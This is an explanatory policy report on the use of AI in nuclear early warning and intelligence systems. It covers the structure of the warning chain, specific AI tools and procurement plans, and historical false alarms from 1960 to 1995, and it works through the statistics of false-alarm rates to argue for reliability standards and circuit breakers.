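# Reliability standards and circuit breakers for AI in nuclear early warning and intelligence systems

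## How nuclear warning and intelligence systems work, and where AI is entering them

A nuclear early warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and crews that detect missile launches and report them to a country's leaders. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which includes everything leaders use to learn of an attack, decide how to respond, and send or withhold orders. Intelligence services work alongside it, using intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) to give leaders a slower picture of what an adversary's forces are doing and what the adversary may intend.

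The United States built its warning system in stages. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces it back to a line of fifty-seven radar stations around the Arctic Circle, which the United States and Canada completed in 1957 to watch for Soviet bombers. Those radars could not detect intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which the Soviet Union had developed by the same year. The US Air Force added missile-warning radars in 1961 and infrared satellites in the 1970s. The whole NC3 system now has more than 250 components.

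Artificial intelligence is the newest layer of these systems. Most of it is machine learning, software that learns rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Such software can contribute to a false alarm, which is a warning of an attack that isn't happening, or to a missed attack, which is a real one the system doesn't report. Before a state relies on it, somebody has to decide how rare those errors must be, show that they are that rare, and provide a way to stop the ones that still occur. Much of the evidence is secret, and the public evidence comes largely from press releases, procurement notices, testimony and company statements, which differ a good deal in how much they can prove.

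### From liftoff to the president

An ICBM launched towards the continental United States burns its engines for the first few minutes of flight, giving off intense heat that the satellites of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS) detect from geosynchronous orbit. Computers on the ground join successive sightings of the hot spot into a track and estimate the object's speed and direction. In Fox News' *New missile defense tech destroys incoming nukes faster*, a senior Pentagon official described a formula that tracks the heat source, after which "we start turning on radar". Space Force crews, including the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado, judge whether the track is a missile.

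Once the engines stop, the missile coasts through space and ground radars track it. These radars are in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom, and they can detect a missile only after it rises above their horizon. Dual phenomenology means confirming a warning with two sensors that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, because the same thing seldom fools both. For example, sunlight reflecting off high clouds can look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but radar would not detect a missile.

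If the track has not been ruled out as a false alarm, duty officers convene a warning conference, a secure call between the warning crews and the command posts. If the threat still looks real, they add the president to the call. According to Cortino and Murphy, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon is the main hub serving the president and senior defence leaders. A second command post, in Omaha, belongs to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces and can send launch orders to silos, bombers and submarines.

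The table sets out how the minutes might fall for a thirty-minute flight.

| Step | Minutes after liftoff | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared satellite detects the launch | 2 | Published as "within minutes"; the exact value is an assumption |
| Ground computers form a track and the crew makes a first judgement | 2 to 4 | Assumption |
| Radar confirms | 10 | Assumption |
| Warning conference assesses the threat and reaches the president | 10 to 15 | Assumption |
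| President hears the options and decides | 15 to 25 | Assumption |
| Order reaches the silos and missiles leave | 25 to 30 | Assumption |
| Warheads land | 30 | Published as under thirty minutes |

Only the detection time and the flight time come from published sources. Cortino and Murphy give both, and Fox News puts the flight at 20 to 30 minutes. The times in between are illustrative and calculated with round numbers. If the flight took 20 minutes and the earlier steps took just as long as before, the president would lose the ten minutes for a decision. People would then have to overlap the steps or skip one, and the six-minute wait for the radar is an obvious candidate. A submarine firing from near the coast would leave even less time.

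The deadline comes from launch under attack, the option of firing nuclear weapons after warning of incoming missiles but before they land. Silos are in fixed locations that an adversary knows, so a president who waits for the first detonations may lose the missiles inside them. Supporters argue that an adversary who expects a launch under attack gains nothing by striking the silos. Critics reply that submarines at sea would survive such a strike and therefore already deter it. Launching under attack depends more on the warning being right than waiting does, because nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

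### Tactical and strategic warning

All of the above concerns tactical warning, which means that missiles are in flight. Strategic warning is the judgement that an adversary is preparing an attack. Analysts might base it on submarines leaving port, warheads leaving storage, intercepted orders or the movements of leaders, and it can build up over days or weeks. Unlike a rocket plume, an intention to attack has no known physical signature, and a convoy of mobile launchers on exercise can look the same as one on its way to war.

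In practice, leaders receive strategic and tactical warning together. The Pentagon's list of NC3 functions, which Cortino and Murphy reproduce, begins with "situation monitoring", which draws on sensor data, field commanders' assessments, classified intelligence and open sources. Strategic warning therefore affects how people interpret tactical warning. A crew that sees an odd track on a quiet day will suspect the sensor first, but after a week of reports that the adversary is dispersing its forces, it has more reason to suspect a missile. An AI system that misreads a military exercise when analysing intelligence could therefore help turn a sensor fault into a false alarm days later, even if it is not part of the early warning system.

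### Accidental, unauthorised and mistaken use

Nuclear weapons could go off or be launched without good reason in several ways, and the safeguards differ. Accidental use results from a malfunction or mishap, not a decision. Unauthorised use occurs when someone acts without the authority to order it. Mistaken use occurs when a leader with that authority gives a valid order based on false information.

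American nuclear forces follow an "always/never" rule. According to Cortino and Murphy, forces must always be able to carry out a presidential launch order, and a weapon must never be launched or detonated by accident or without the president's authority. Locks, codes and procedures serve the "never" half. But a launch that the president ordered by mistake, in response to a false warning, would satisfy both halves. A Soviet satellite system created the danger of such a mistake in 1983, when it reported American missiles that nobody had fired. AI in warning and intelligence systems mainly affects this danger.

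### AI in the American warning chain

Nuclear warning systems have long used automation. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the existing American systems as semi-automated, with computers detecting and tracking possible launches and people interpreting them. The effect of adding machine learning depends on the job it does. It may filter out data before anyone sees them, classify an event with a label such as "missile", or advise people by giving them an assessment to weigh. A filter's mistakes are the hardest for an operator to catch, because the filter has removed the evidence of them.

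The best-documented American case is False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, which the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing for SBIRS in 2024. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) explains that the Space Force wanted it because its personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false events for every real one. That ratio implies five or six real events a month, presumably including missile tests and launches in regional wars. Sodders calls the rest false alarms, but they are stray tracks that crews dismiss at their consoles, not warnings that reach a president.

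The software compares dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, and classifies it as real or false. According to Sodders, a proof-of-concept study on more than 100,000 tracks showed that it could cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding a single real event. Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* page claims a 70 per cent cut. Based on the Space Force's monthly count, crews would still see about 1,300 false tracks a month at the first rate or 1,950 at the second. Keeping every real event matters more than cutting false tracks, but the strength of this evidence depends on how many of the study's tracks were real, which Sodders does not report. If the study had the same mix as daily operations, about 83 were real.

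Public accounts also disagree about what happens to a rejected track. Sodders writes of reducing the false events that operators see, which makes the software a filter, so a wrongly rejected missile would disappear from the screen. John Stengel, a Northrop director, told the trade outlet C4ISRNET that the software would still show the operator a doubtful track, with a message that it does not look like a real missile. This second design, a classifier, is better because a wrongly rejected missile stays on the screen, but how much better depends on the operator, who may ignore a track labeled that way. Stengel added that Northrop would have to add new foreign weapons to the training data as they appeared.

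The Space Force expected to accept the software by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, and Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* also gave 2025 as the start of operational use. That use has not been publicly confirmed. Agahi, writing in November 2026, still describes it as software Northrop was developing in 2024, so it belongs under "in development, fielding unconfirmed".

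Crews have FORGE, the new ground system that processes infrared satellite data, but it is uncertain whether the system uses AI. Space Operations Command did not mention AI when it announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron had accepted the second delivery of FORGE on 23 September 2025. The claim that FORGE uses AI comes from its developer, SciTec, whose president says the company applies AI and machine learning to "ingest and process" data from all orbits in real time, which suggests filtering or classification. Earlier, in Fox News' *New Air Force technology aims to stop nuclear attacks faster*, a Raytheon engineer described a FORGE prototype with AI that would match incoming data against a database of known patterns.

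In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial firms, published a more ambitious plan. Its solicitation, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with bids due on the 24th of that month, seeks software that fuses satellite imagery, radar, live video, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The software would classify events, attribute them to particular actors, and send operators alerts with confidence scores. It would also feed automated command-and-control systems directly. The unit asks that the alerts suit workflows with an analyst in the loop, workflows that a person only supervises, and automated workflows.

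No fielded version exists, and the solicitation concerns space and missile threats without mentioning nuclear warning. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) discusses it in the context of missile defence, where operators short of interceptors must quickly decide what to shoot at. Agahi treats the solicitation as a sign of where nuclear warning may go, which is a reasonable inference because missile defence and nuclear warning use some of the same satellites and radars.

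The solicitation requires data to reach the display within five seconds, and preferably within two, but sets no numerical limit on false or missed detections. Vendors must supply documentation that lets the government evaluate their models and training data. However, the solicitation lists a demonstrated ability to validate performance on representative test cases only among the "differentiators" that strengthen a bid. This is an early procurement notice, and stricter requirements may follow, perhaps in classified form.

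Fusion can also weaken dual phenomenology, in which infrared and radar check each other because a fault in one does not affect the other. If a single program combines the two and issues one score, a fault in that program can corrupt the data from both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The risk would depend largely on whether crews kept the separate displays, which the solicitation does not specify.

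### China, India and Russia

The widest public inventory is Saalman's (2026) survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, which draws on official documents and on technical, media and industry reports. Most of its entries concern aircraft, drones, missile guidance or weapons maintenance. The table lists the entries closest to warning and intelligence. Several of the jobs in the third column are inferred from her descriptions.

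| Country | Use | Job | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Deep learning for target recognition, with data from several radars | Classifies | In development since 2015 |
| China | Predicting the course of hypersonic glide vehicles | Advises | Reported research |
| China | Recognising small objects on board the Jilin-1 observation satellite | Classifies | Reportedly in orbit since 2022 |
| China | Multilingual text processing for a military unit | Filters | On order; use unknown |
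| China | Military AI linked to the commercial language models Ernie Bot and Spark | Advises | Experiment |
| India | Faster processing of reconnaissance imagery on Rafale aircraft | Filters or classifies | Fielded, by Saalman's account |
| India | Evaluation of threat patterns; language models | Advises | Nuclear use only a possibility |
| United States | Generative AI for command and control and decision support | Advises | Pilot projects announced in December 2024 |
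| United States | NC3 equipment, including presidential voice conferencing | Unspecified | Potential use only |

None of the Chinese entries documents AI in use at an operational missile-warning centre. Saalman cites outside analysts who believe China is building a layered network of early warning satellites and radars, and she writes that AI would "ostensibly" help its missile force sift the data. A 2020 Chinese contract for an AI-based "early warning platform" concerns cyber threats. The evidence is firmer for surveillance, which feeds strategic warning. Saalman cites reports that an AI-equipped satellite tracked the US aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in 2022, and that Jilin-1 identifies small objects with 95 per cent precision. If "precision" has its technical meaning here, one in twenty of the objects Jilin-1 flags is misidentified.

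Official Indian sources contain almost nothing on nuclear uses of AI. The survey includes the Rafale's image processor because the aircraft is nuclear-capable. Discussion of AI in Indian missile defence is limited to a few academic analyses. The last American row in the table is no better supported, since it comes from an Air Force list of systems where AI might be used.

Saalman's survey leaves out Russia. Russia operates launch-detection satellites and large warning radars, and it inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for sending launch orders after an attack had cut off the leadership. Perimeter, which often comes up in discussions of AI, is an older kind of automation in which engineers wrote the rules themselves. Public sources neither establish nor rule out that Russia has added machine learning to Perimeter or to its warning sensors, so American and Chinese planners have to allow for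 both possibilities.

### The benefits that commanders claim

General Anthony Cotton made the case for AI in NC3 most fully as head of STRATCOM. In 2024 remarks reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI 'Will Enhance' Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, he said that advanced systems can inform leaders "faster and more efficiently" and give them more "decision space". He expected AI to automate data collection, speed up sharing with allies and strengthen deterrence, but insisted that the decision stay with humans. In March 2025 testimony quoted by Saalman, he said that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". Some Chinese scholars make a similar argument. According to Saalman, a 2018 report from Tsinghua University held that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information where states do not trust each other.

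The claim about time is somewhat doubtful for tactical warning. Software cannot lengthen a missile's flight or bring it above a radar's horizon sooner. It can shorten processing, but the Defense Innovation Unit's minimum requirement and preferred target differ by only three seconds. The argument about attention is stronger. A crew with a fifth as many stray tracks to dismiss can look longer at each remaining track, and Agahi adds that AI might recognise when a faulty sensor has produced a warning. AI could save a lot of time in strategic warning, where analysts may spend hours or days on reports and images. Cotton and the companies have published no trial that measures any of these gains with working crews.

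Cotton also asked for research into cascading effects between AI models, unexpected behaviour, and the "indirect integration" of AI into nuclear decisions. Most of the uses described here are indirect in this sense. Nearly all would change what a person sees before deciding whether to launch a weapon, and none would launch one itself.

Two kinds of protection apply to software in that position. A reliability standard sets out in advance how often the software may fail, in which direction and under what conditions, and what evidence is needed to show that it meets those limits. For the false-track software, the standard would include a limit on the share of real missiles it may reject. A circuit breaker is a technical or procedural device that interrupts a process when a stated condition is met, so that an error cannot spread. One example would be a rule that no infrared warning may go forward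 as a confirmed attack until a radar has detected the same missile. The rule would have to hold even when the software reports high confidence and time is short.

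## What caused past false alarms and what stopped them

The best public count of false nuclear warnings comes from a US Senate inquiry into two incidents in June 1980, when NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command responsible for missile warning, sent out false reports of a Soviet attack. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of conference. Duty officers held a missile display conference to examine any signal that needed explaining. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have added the president.

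| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Roughly one conference in a thousand went to the second level, the threat assessment conference, and none had ever gone to the third. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, counts five threat assessment conferences, including one on 6 June 1980. The correct number is probably four, because an official noted in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, that the alarm had stayed below that level.

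These counts leave out false messages that arose inside the computers and communications equipment. Every routine conference followed either a physical signal at a sensor or a change to a sensor's set-up. NORAD estimated that there were two or three of these internal false messages a year, but nobody kept records of them before June 1980. The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 were both of this kind.

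### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

On 5 October 1960, the new radar station at Thule, in Greenland, picked up the rising Moon and reported a missile attack. The station had begun initial operations four days earlier, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, an Air Force study of the radar network. The Air Force had asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric effects. But to save money, it opened Thule with four scanning radars and without the tracking radars that would have reduced false alarms. It had already approved adding one tracking radar in August 1960, before the Moon false alarm.

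A radar measures distance by timing an echo. An echo from the Moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent more pulses. The computers most likely matched the Moon's echo to a later pulse, which made the Moon look like an object within the radar's range of 2,500 nautical miles.

The warning reached NORAD headquarters in Colorado. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes bombers waiting on runways while Holmes, who had led the radar project, was at home listening to a description of the echoes by telephone. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), which draws on a once-secret official history, reports only that people quickly realized the warning was false.

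Popular accounts of the Moon false alarm add conflicting details. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* describes dozens of missiles, while Time's *Television Actuals* describes more than a hundred objects. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) gives the reported certainty of an attack as 99.9 per cent. A chronology by Det danske Fredsakademi, a Danish peace organisation, reprints a story of fuelled missiles and twenty minutes of suspense. The duration of the alarm is therefore uncertain. The remedy is also uncertain, although a contributor to *Is the Moon Often Mistaken for a UFO?*, an online physics discussion, recalled a workaround that removed the Moon's echoes for nearly forty years.

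### Test data at NORAD, 1979

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data got into the live warning display in a way that nobody could reproduce afterwards. Four months later NORAD's commander still did not know whether a person, a computer or both had failed. The usual story is that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

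The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command post and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. NORAD launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews boarded their aircraft and that the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm any missiles. The group's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* adds that radar sites had not detected any either.

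The group also writes that "leaders decided against retaliation", which claims more than the record shows. Senator Hart later asked NORAD why nobody had told the president or the defence secretary. NORAD's briefers answered that almost from the start they had thought the warning was very probably false.

Sources disagree about the date of another famous episode. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote that an aide woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 3 a.m. to report some 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from calling President Carter when the aide called a third time to cancel the warning. The Archive, quoting Gates, dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. June fits better, because the 1979 alarm started shortly before 9 a.m., according to PBS's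 *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, whereas the June alarm began before 2:30 a.m.

NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was denied for lack of funds. After the alarm, it built a test facility away from the live system, and the facility began operating in September 1980.

### The faulty chip, 1980

NORAD continuously sent a filler message to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a chip in the device that assembled these messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds. Nobody raised an alert, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

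At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. According to Hart and Goldwater, SAC telephoned NORAD, which had detected nothing. Within two minutes, the SAC duty controller had nevertheless ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. About ten minutes into the alarm, the Pentagon's screen also showed missiles, and the duty officer there called a missile display conference. The US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to Carter, adds that a display soon showed 220 missiles that had already landed.

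*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the night from declassified records that disagree in places. NORAD judged the data false about a minute after the conference began. Nine minutes later, the Pentagon officer still raised it to a threat assessment conference, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The alarm lasted 33 minutes. Hart and Goldwater say the upgrade was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous, and it is hard to see why an officer who wanted to end an alarm would take a step that launched an aircraft.

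The crews had reason to disbelieve their screens because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of an attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screen stayed clear throughout because its data arrived by another route. That helped its officers recognise the error, but they could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else.

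Engineers then returned the computers to the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and it recurred on 6 June. Brown admitted that the program they had installed to catch it had failed. SAC started its engines again. According to *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD talking paper, the Pentagon's conference ended within about four minutes of the first display. SAC ended its alert 17 minutes after that display, according to Brown's memo.

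The repairs addressed both the chip and the route the error had taken. NORAD removed the missile count from the filler message, added error-checking codes and installed a display of its outgoing messages. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers. This check is a circuit breaker in the sense used here, and it cost almost nothing. All the repairs, including those for the 1979 false alarm, cost over $16 million, according to GAO (1985). GAO also found that year that false events had not stopped.

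The chip probably caused the false alarms, but some doubt remains. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests. Podvig points out that random twos do not explain the 9,000 missiles one screen showed on 28 May or the six another showed on 6 June.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites, 1983

The American alarms left logs and memos. Moscow has released nothing comparable about its own, and historians rely mostly on interviews and public statements.

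Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre south of Moscow received satellite reports of one American missile launch, then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. In later interviews he said that he distrusted the new system and did not believe the United States would start a war with five missiles. Soviet radars detected no missiles in the following minutes. The accepted explanation is that the satellite system registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket plumes, and engineers reportedly rewrote the software meant to filter out such reflections.

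Petrov deserves credit for stopping a false report early, at a time when Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack, but nobody has produced evidence that he alone prevented a nuclear war. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) gives the popular version, in which "only a doubting overnight officer" stopped a Soviet launch. But Petrov ran a warning shift and had no authority to launch. If he had reported the attack as real, his superiors would still have had to believe him, and the radars would still have shown no missiles. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that no definitive information exists on the role of launching on warning in Soviet policy.

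### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks before, but the notice did not reach the radar crews. A Russian radar detected the rocket, which climbed much as a submarine-launched missile would. The warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase is a portable terminal for consulting commanders and authorising a launch. The alarm ended within minutes, once the radar data showed the rocket heading away from Russia.

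This alarm reached a higher level of command than the other four, and popular accounts often say Yeltsin was minutes from ordering a strike. His statement doesn't show that anyone recommended one, and some specialists doubt that the officers involved ever thought the rocket was an attack. Afterwards, the two governments reviewed how such notices were passed on. In 2000, Russia and the United States agreed to set up a joint centre for exchanging launch data, but it never opened.

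### How near any launch was

By the autumn of 1979 the American war plan included an option to launch under attack, so a false alarm was a real danger. The National Security Archive's 2019 collection records that Colonel William Odom, a White House military adviser, wanted the option removed because he thought the warning systems were "just not good enough". In June 1980, however, no bomber taxied, and nobody convened the conference that would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had in no way been close to nuclear war and that "the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the machines.

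GAO was more concerned, and wrote in 1981 that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the same errors could have escalated much further if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or if relations had been worse. The 1979 alarm supports his argument, because low tension at the time was one reason officers doubted it. Hart and Goldwater are right about what happened, but the safe outcome of past alarms is weak evidence that the same alarms would end safely in a crisis.

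### Sorting the causes and the checks

| Alarm | Main cause | What ended it | Probable effect of a modern classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, 1960 | Natural phenomenon | Diagnosis of the Moon's echoes | Helpful, if trained on such echoes |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data | Sensors had detected nothing | Error harder to see |
| NORAD, 1980 | Hardware, with poor message design | Sensors had detected nothing; screens disagreed | None at the sensors; error harder to see if AI produced the display |
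| Soviet satellites, 1983 | Natural phenomenon | Petrov's judgement; no radar confirmation | Possibly helpful |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Missing notification | The rocket's course | None |

Software contributed to several of these alarms, though the table doesn't list it as the main cause of any. GAO blamed NORAD's failures on procedural errors and software design, since a better message format would have made the bad chip harmless.

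When an alarm comes from a real object in flight, tracking the object usually shows whether it is a threat. In March 1980, one of several Soviet test missiles appeared to threaten Alaska, Canada and part of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the conference ended after five minutes, when the impact points turned out to be in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. The June alarm came from a computer fault, which left no object to track, and it lasted more than six times as long.

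Checking warnings against the sensors stopped false alarms caused by internal faults, but the same check can miss a real attack. In *Bolt Out of the Blue*, published in War on the Rocks, Nuño and Standley recall that radar operators detected the aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor in 1941, and that headquarters explained the report away. They warn of a "silent sensor syndrome", in which software that waits for several sensors to agree misses real events. For example, if two independent sensors each detected 95 per cent of launches, a rule that accepted either one would catch 99.75 per cent, and a rule that required both would catch about 90 per cent.

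### What a modern classifier would have changed

Machine learning is most useful against natural causes that recur. Given enough labelled examples, a classifier could learn to reject glinting clouds, much as Northrop Grumman's software is designed to reject stray tracks. But Thule was four days old in 1960 and the Soviet satellites were fairly new in 1983, so a classifier would have had few examples to learn from. A simple rule would be enough for the Moon, because astronomers can predict its position exactly.

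The 1979 case is more worrying because NORAD's screens showed a simulated mass nuclear attack. Nobody has recordings of a real one, so a classifier meant to recognise such an attack must be trained on similar simulations. Given the 1979 data, it would probably have reported an attack with high confidence, and its agreement with the display would have looked like confirmation.

In 1980 the sensors and the computers that analysed their data both worked. The error entered later, while the equipment was preparing messages for other command posts, so a classifier at either earlier stage would have changed nothing. Podvig asks what would have happened if the crews had been looking at an AI-generated assessment instead of a row of numbers. A call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD's officers did not know how the software had produced the assessment. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green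 likewise warn in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that badly applied automation could make early warning more opaque to its users. The raw numbers in 1980 were obviously absurd, and software that turned them into a plausible summary would have removed one of the crews' best clues.

In 1995, Russian radar crews detected a real rocket, and a classifier that labelled it a ballistic missile would have been very nearly correct. The crews needed the information in Norway's letter announcing the launch. A program that compared each new track with a list of announced launches could have supplied it, and engineers could have written that program without machine learning.

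## How rare false warnings would have to be

A warning system can detect 99 of every 100 attacks, give a false alarm only once in ten years, and still be wrong nearly every time it reports an attack. This is because the base rate of nuclear attacks, or how often they occur, is so low that even occasional false alarms will outnumber them.

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the exact figure. For warnings that arrive over time, it can be written in rates:

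P(attack given alarm) = aD / (aD + f)

Here a is the number of attacks per year, D is the chance that the system detects an attack, and f is the number of false alarms per year. The top of the fraction is the rate of true alarms, and the bottom is the rate of all alarms.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.001, or one attack in a thousand years, D is 0.99 and f is 0.1. Over 100,000 years the country would suffer 100 attacks and receive 99 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so an alarm would be real about 1 per cent of the time. Perfect detection would hardly change this, because it would add only one true alarm. For 90 per cent of alarms to be real, f would have to fall to about 0.00011 a year, or one false alarm in roughly 9,100 years.

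The 90 per cent threshold is a choice that depends on how bad each mistake would be. If launching on a false alarm is nine times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack, then launching makes sense only when the alarm is more than 90 per cent likely to be real. Someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would set the threshold at 99 per cent, and the limit on false alarms would become one in 100,000 years.

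Here f counts only alarms serious enough to put a launch decision before a leader, which are far rarer than NORAD's routine conferences. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) puts the median rate of such alarms at about 0.01 a year for the United States and Russia together. With the same a and D, 9 per cent of alarms would then be real, and the false-alarm rate would still be about ninety times too high for the 90 per cent target.

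A developer is more likely to report accuracy per track than false alarms per year, and the two measures can give very different impressions. The Space Force's 6,500 potential missile events a month come to 78,000 a year. A classifier that judged 99.99 per cent of them correctly would make about eight mistakes a year. If it were the only safeguard, it would have to make no more than one false report of an attack in about 700 million tracks. No state relies on a classifier alone, so the other sensors and the crews have to supply most of the reliability.

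### What a crisis changes

The illustrative attack rate of one in a thousand years is an average over long periods. Suppose the chance of an attack during a month-long crisis is 1 per cent, equivalent to a rate of 0.12 attacks a year. The table shows how the results change with the attack rate for the same detector.

| Attacks per year (a) | Chance an alarm is real if f is 0.1 | False-alarm rate needed for 90% credibility |
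|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.1% | One in 91,000 years |
| 0.001 | 1% | One in 9,100 years |
| 0.01 | 9% | One in 910 years |
| 0.12 (the crisis) | 54% | One in 76 years |

A false alarm is more dangerous in the crisis because a leader is more likely to believe it. In a calm year, a leader who understands the base rate will assume that an alarm is false. In the crisis, the same leader has good reason to think an alarm is probably real, yet 46 per cent of such alarms would still be false.

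The 54 per cent also depends on the leader's estimate of the attack rate. If analysts, or software they rely on, have mistaken an exercise for preparations for an attack, and the true chance of an attack that month is 0.01 per cent, an alarm has only about a 1 per cent chance of being real, but the leader would still think it more likely real than false.

Warning centres may also accept weaker evidence in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote the analyst Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Political tension could therefore take the place of a second sensor. But tension lasts for weeks, so it would count as the second indication for every false alarm in that time. According to Blair, NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained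 sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack, which would have turned some equipment failures into false alarms.

### The size of the attack as evidence

Petrov doubted that a real attack would involve only five missiles. Bayes' theorem can quantify that doubt by comparing how often real attacks and false alarms would look like what he saw on his screen.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 per cent of real attacks would begin with about five missiles, while half of all false alarms would show about that many. Seeing five missiles would then cut the odds that an alarm is real by a factor of fifty. In the peacetime example, the chance of a real attack would fall from 1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. Now suppose that 90 per cent of real attacks, but only 10 per cent of false alarms, would involve hundreds of missiles. Seeing hundreds would raise the chance from 1 per cent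 to about 8 per cent, so even this alarm would probably be false. False alarms can be large, as NORAD's simulated mass attack of 1979 shows.

Podvig (2025) writes in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the Soviet system graded alarms by size, with levels such as "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch". Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate against a single missile, presumably because they would have thought it was an accident.

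A classifier that judges one track at a time can't use this evidence unless its designers also give it information about the wider situation. Horowitz and colleagues argue more generally that automation often lacks people's flexibility to react to events in context. However, a rule that dismissed every warning of a small attack would also be dangerous, because an adversary might open with a few submarine-launched missiles aimed at the capital and command posts.

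### False alarms against missed attacks

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. For any given system, reducing the chance of one raises the chance of the other, although better sensors can reduce both.

The trade-off comes from the threshold, the score above which the system reports an attack. Suppose a system scores 1,000 harmless events a year. Their scores follow a bell curve, and the scores of real attacks follow a second bell curve of the same width, centred six standard deviations higher. (A standard deviation measures a curve's width.) The last column is again based on one attack in a thousand years.

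| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless event | False alarms | Attacks detected | Chance an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.35 a year | 99.9% | 0.07% |
| 4 | One in 32 years | 98% | 3% |
| 5 | One in 3,500 years | 84% | 75% |
| 6 | One in a million years | 50% | 99.8% |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 5 makes false alarms about 110 times rarer, but the system misses 16 per cent of attacks instead of 2 per cent. Real errors are unlikely to follow a bell curve this far from the average, and test data like NORAD's in 1979 could exceed any of these thresholds.

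US Strategic Command acknowledges the trade-off in a 2011 instruction on missile warning, which may since have been replaced. It states that the relationship between performance and anomalous reports is adjustable, but that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated" (quoted in Hayes 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). Under the instruction, forces within range of short-range missiles get "assured" warning, which puts speed first, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports", but warning of an attack on North America must be unambiguous as well as timely.

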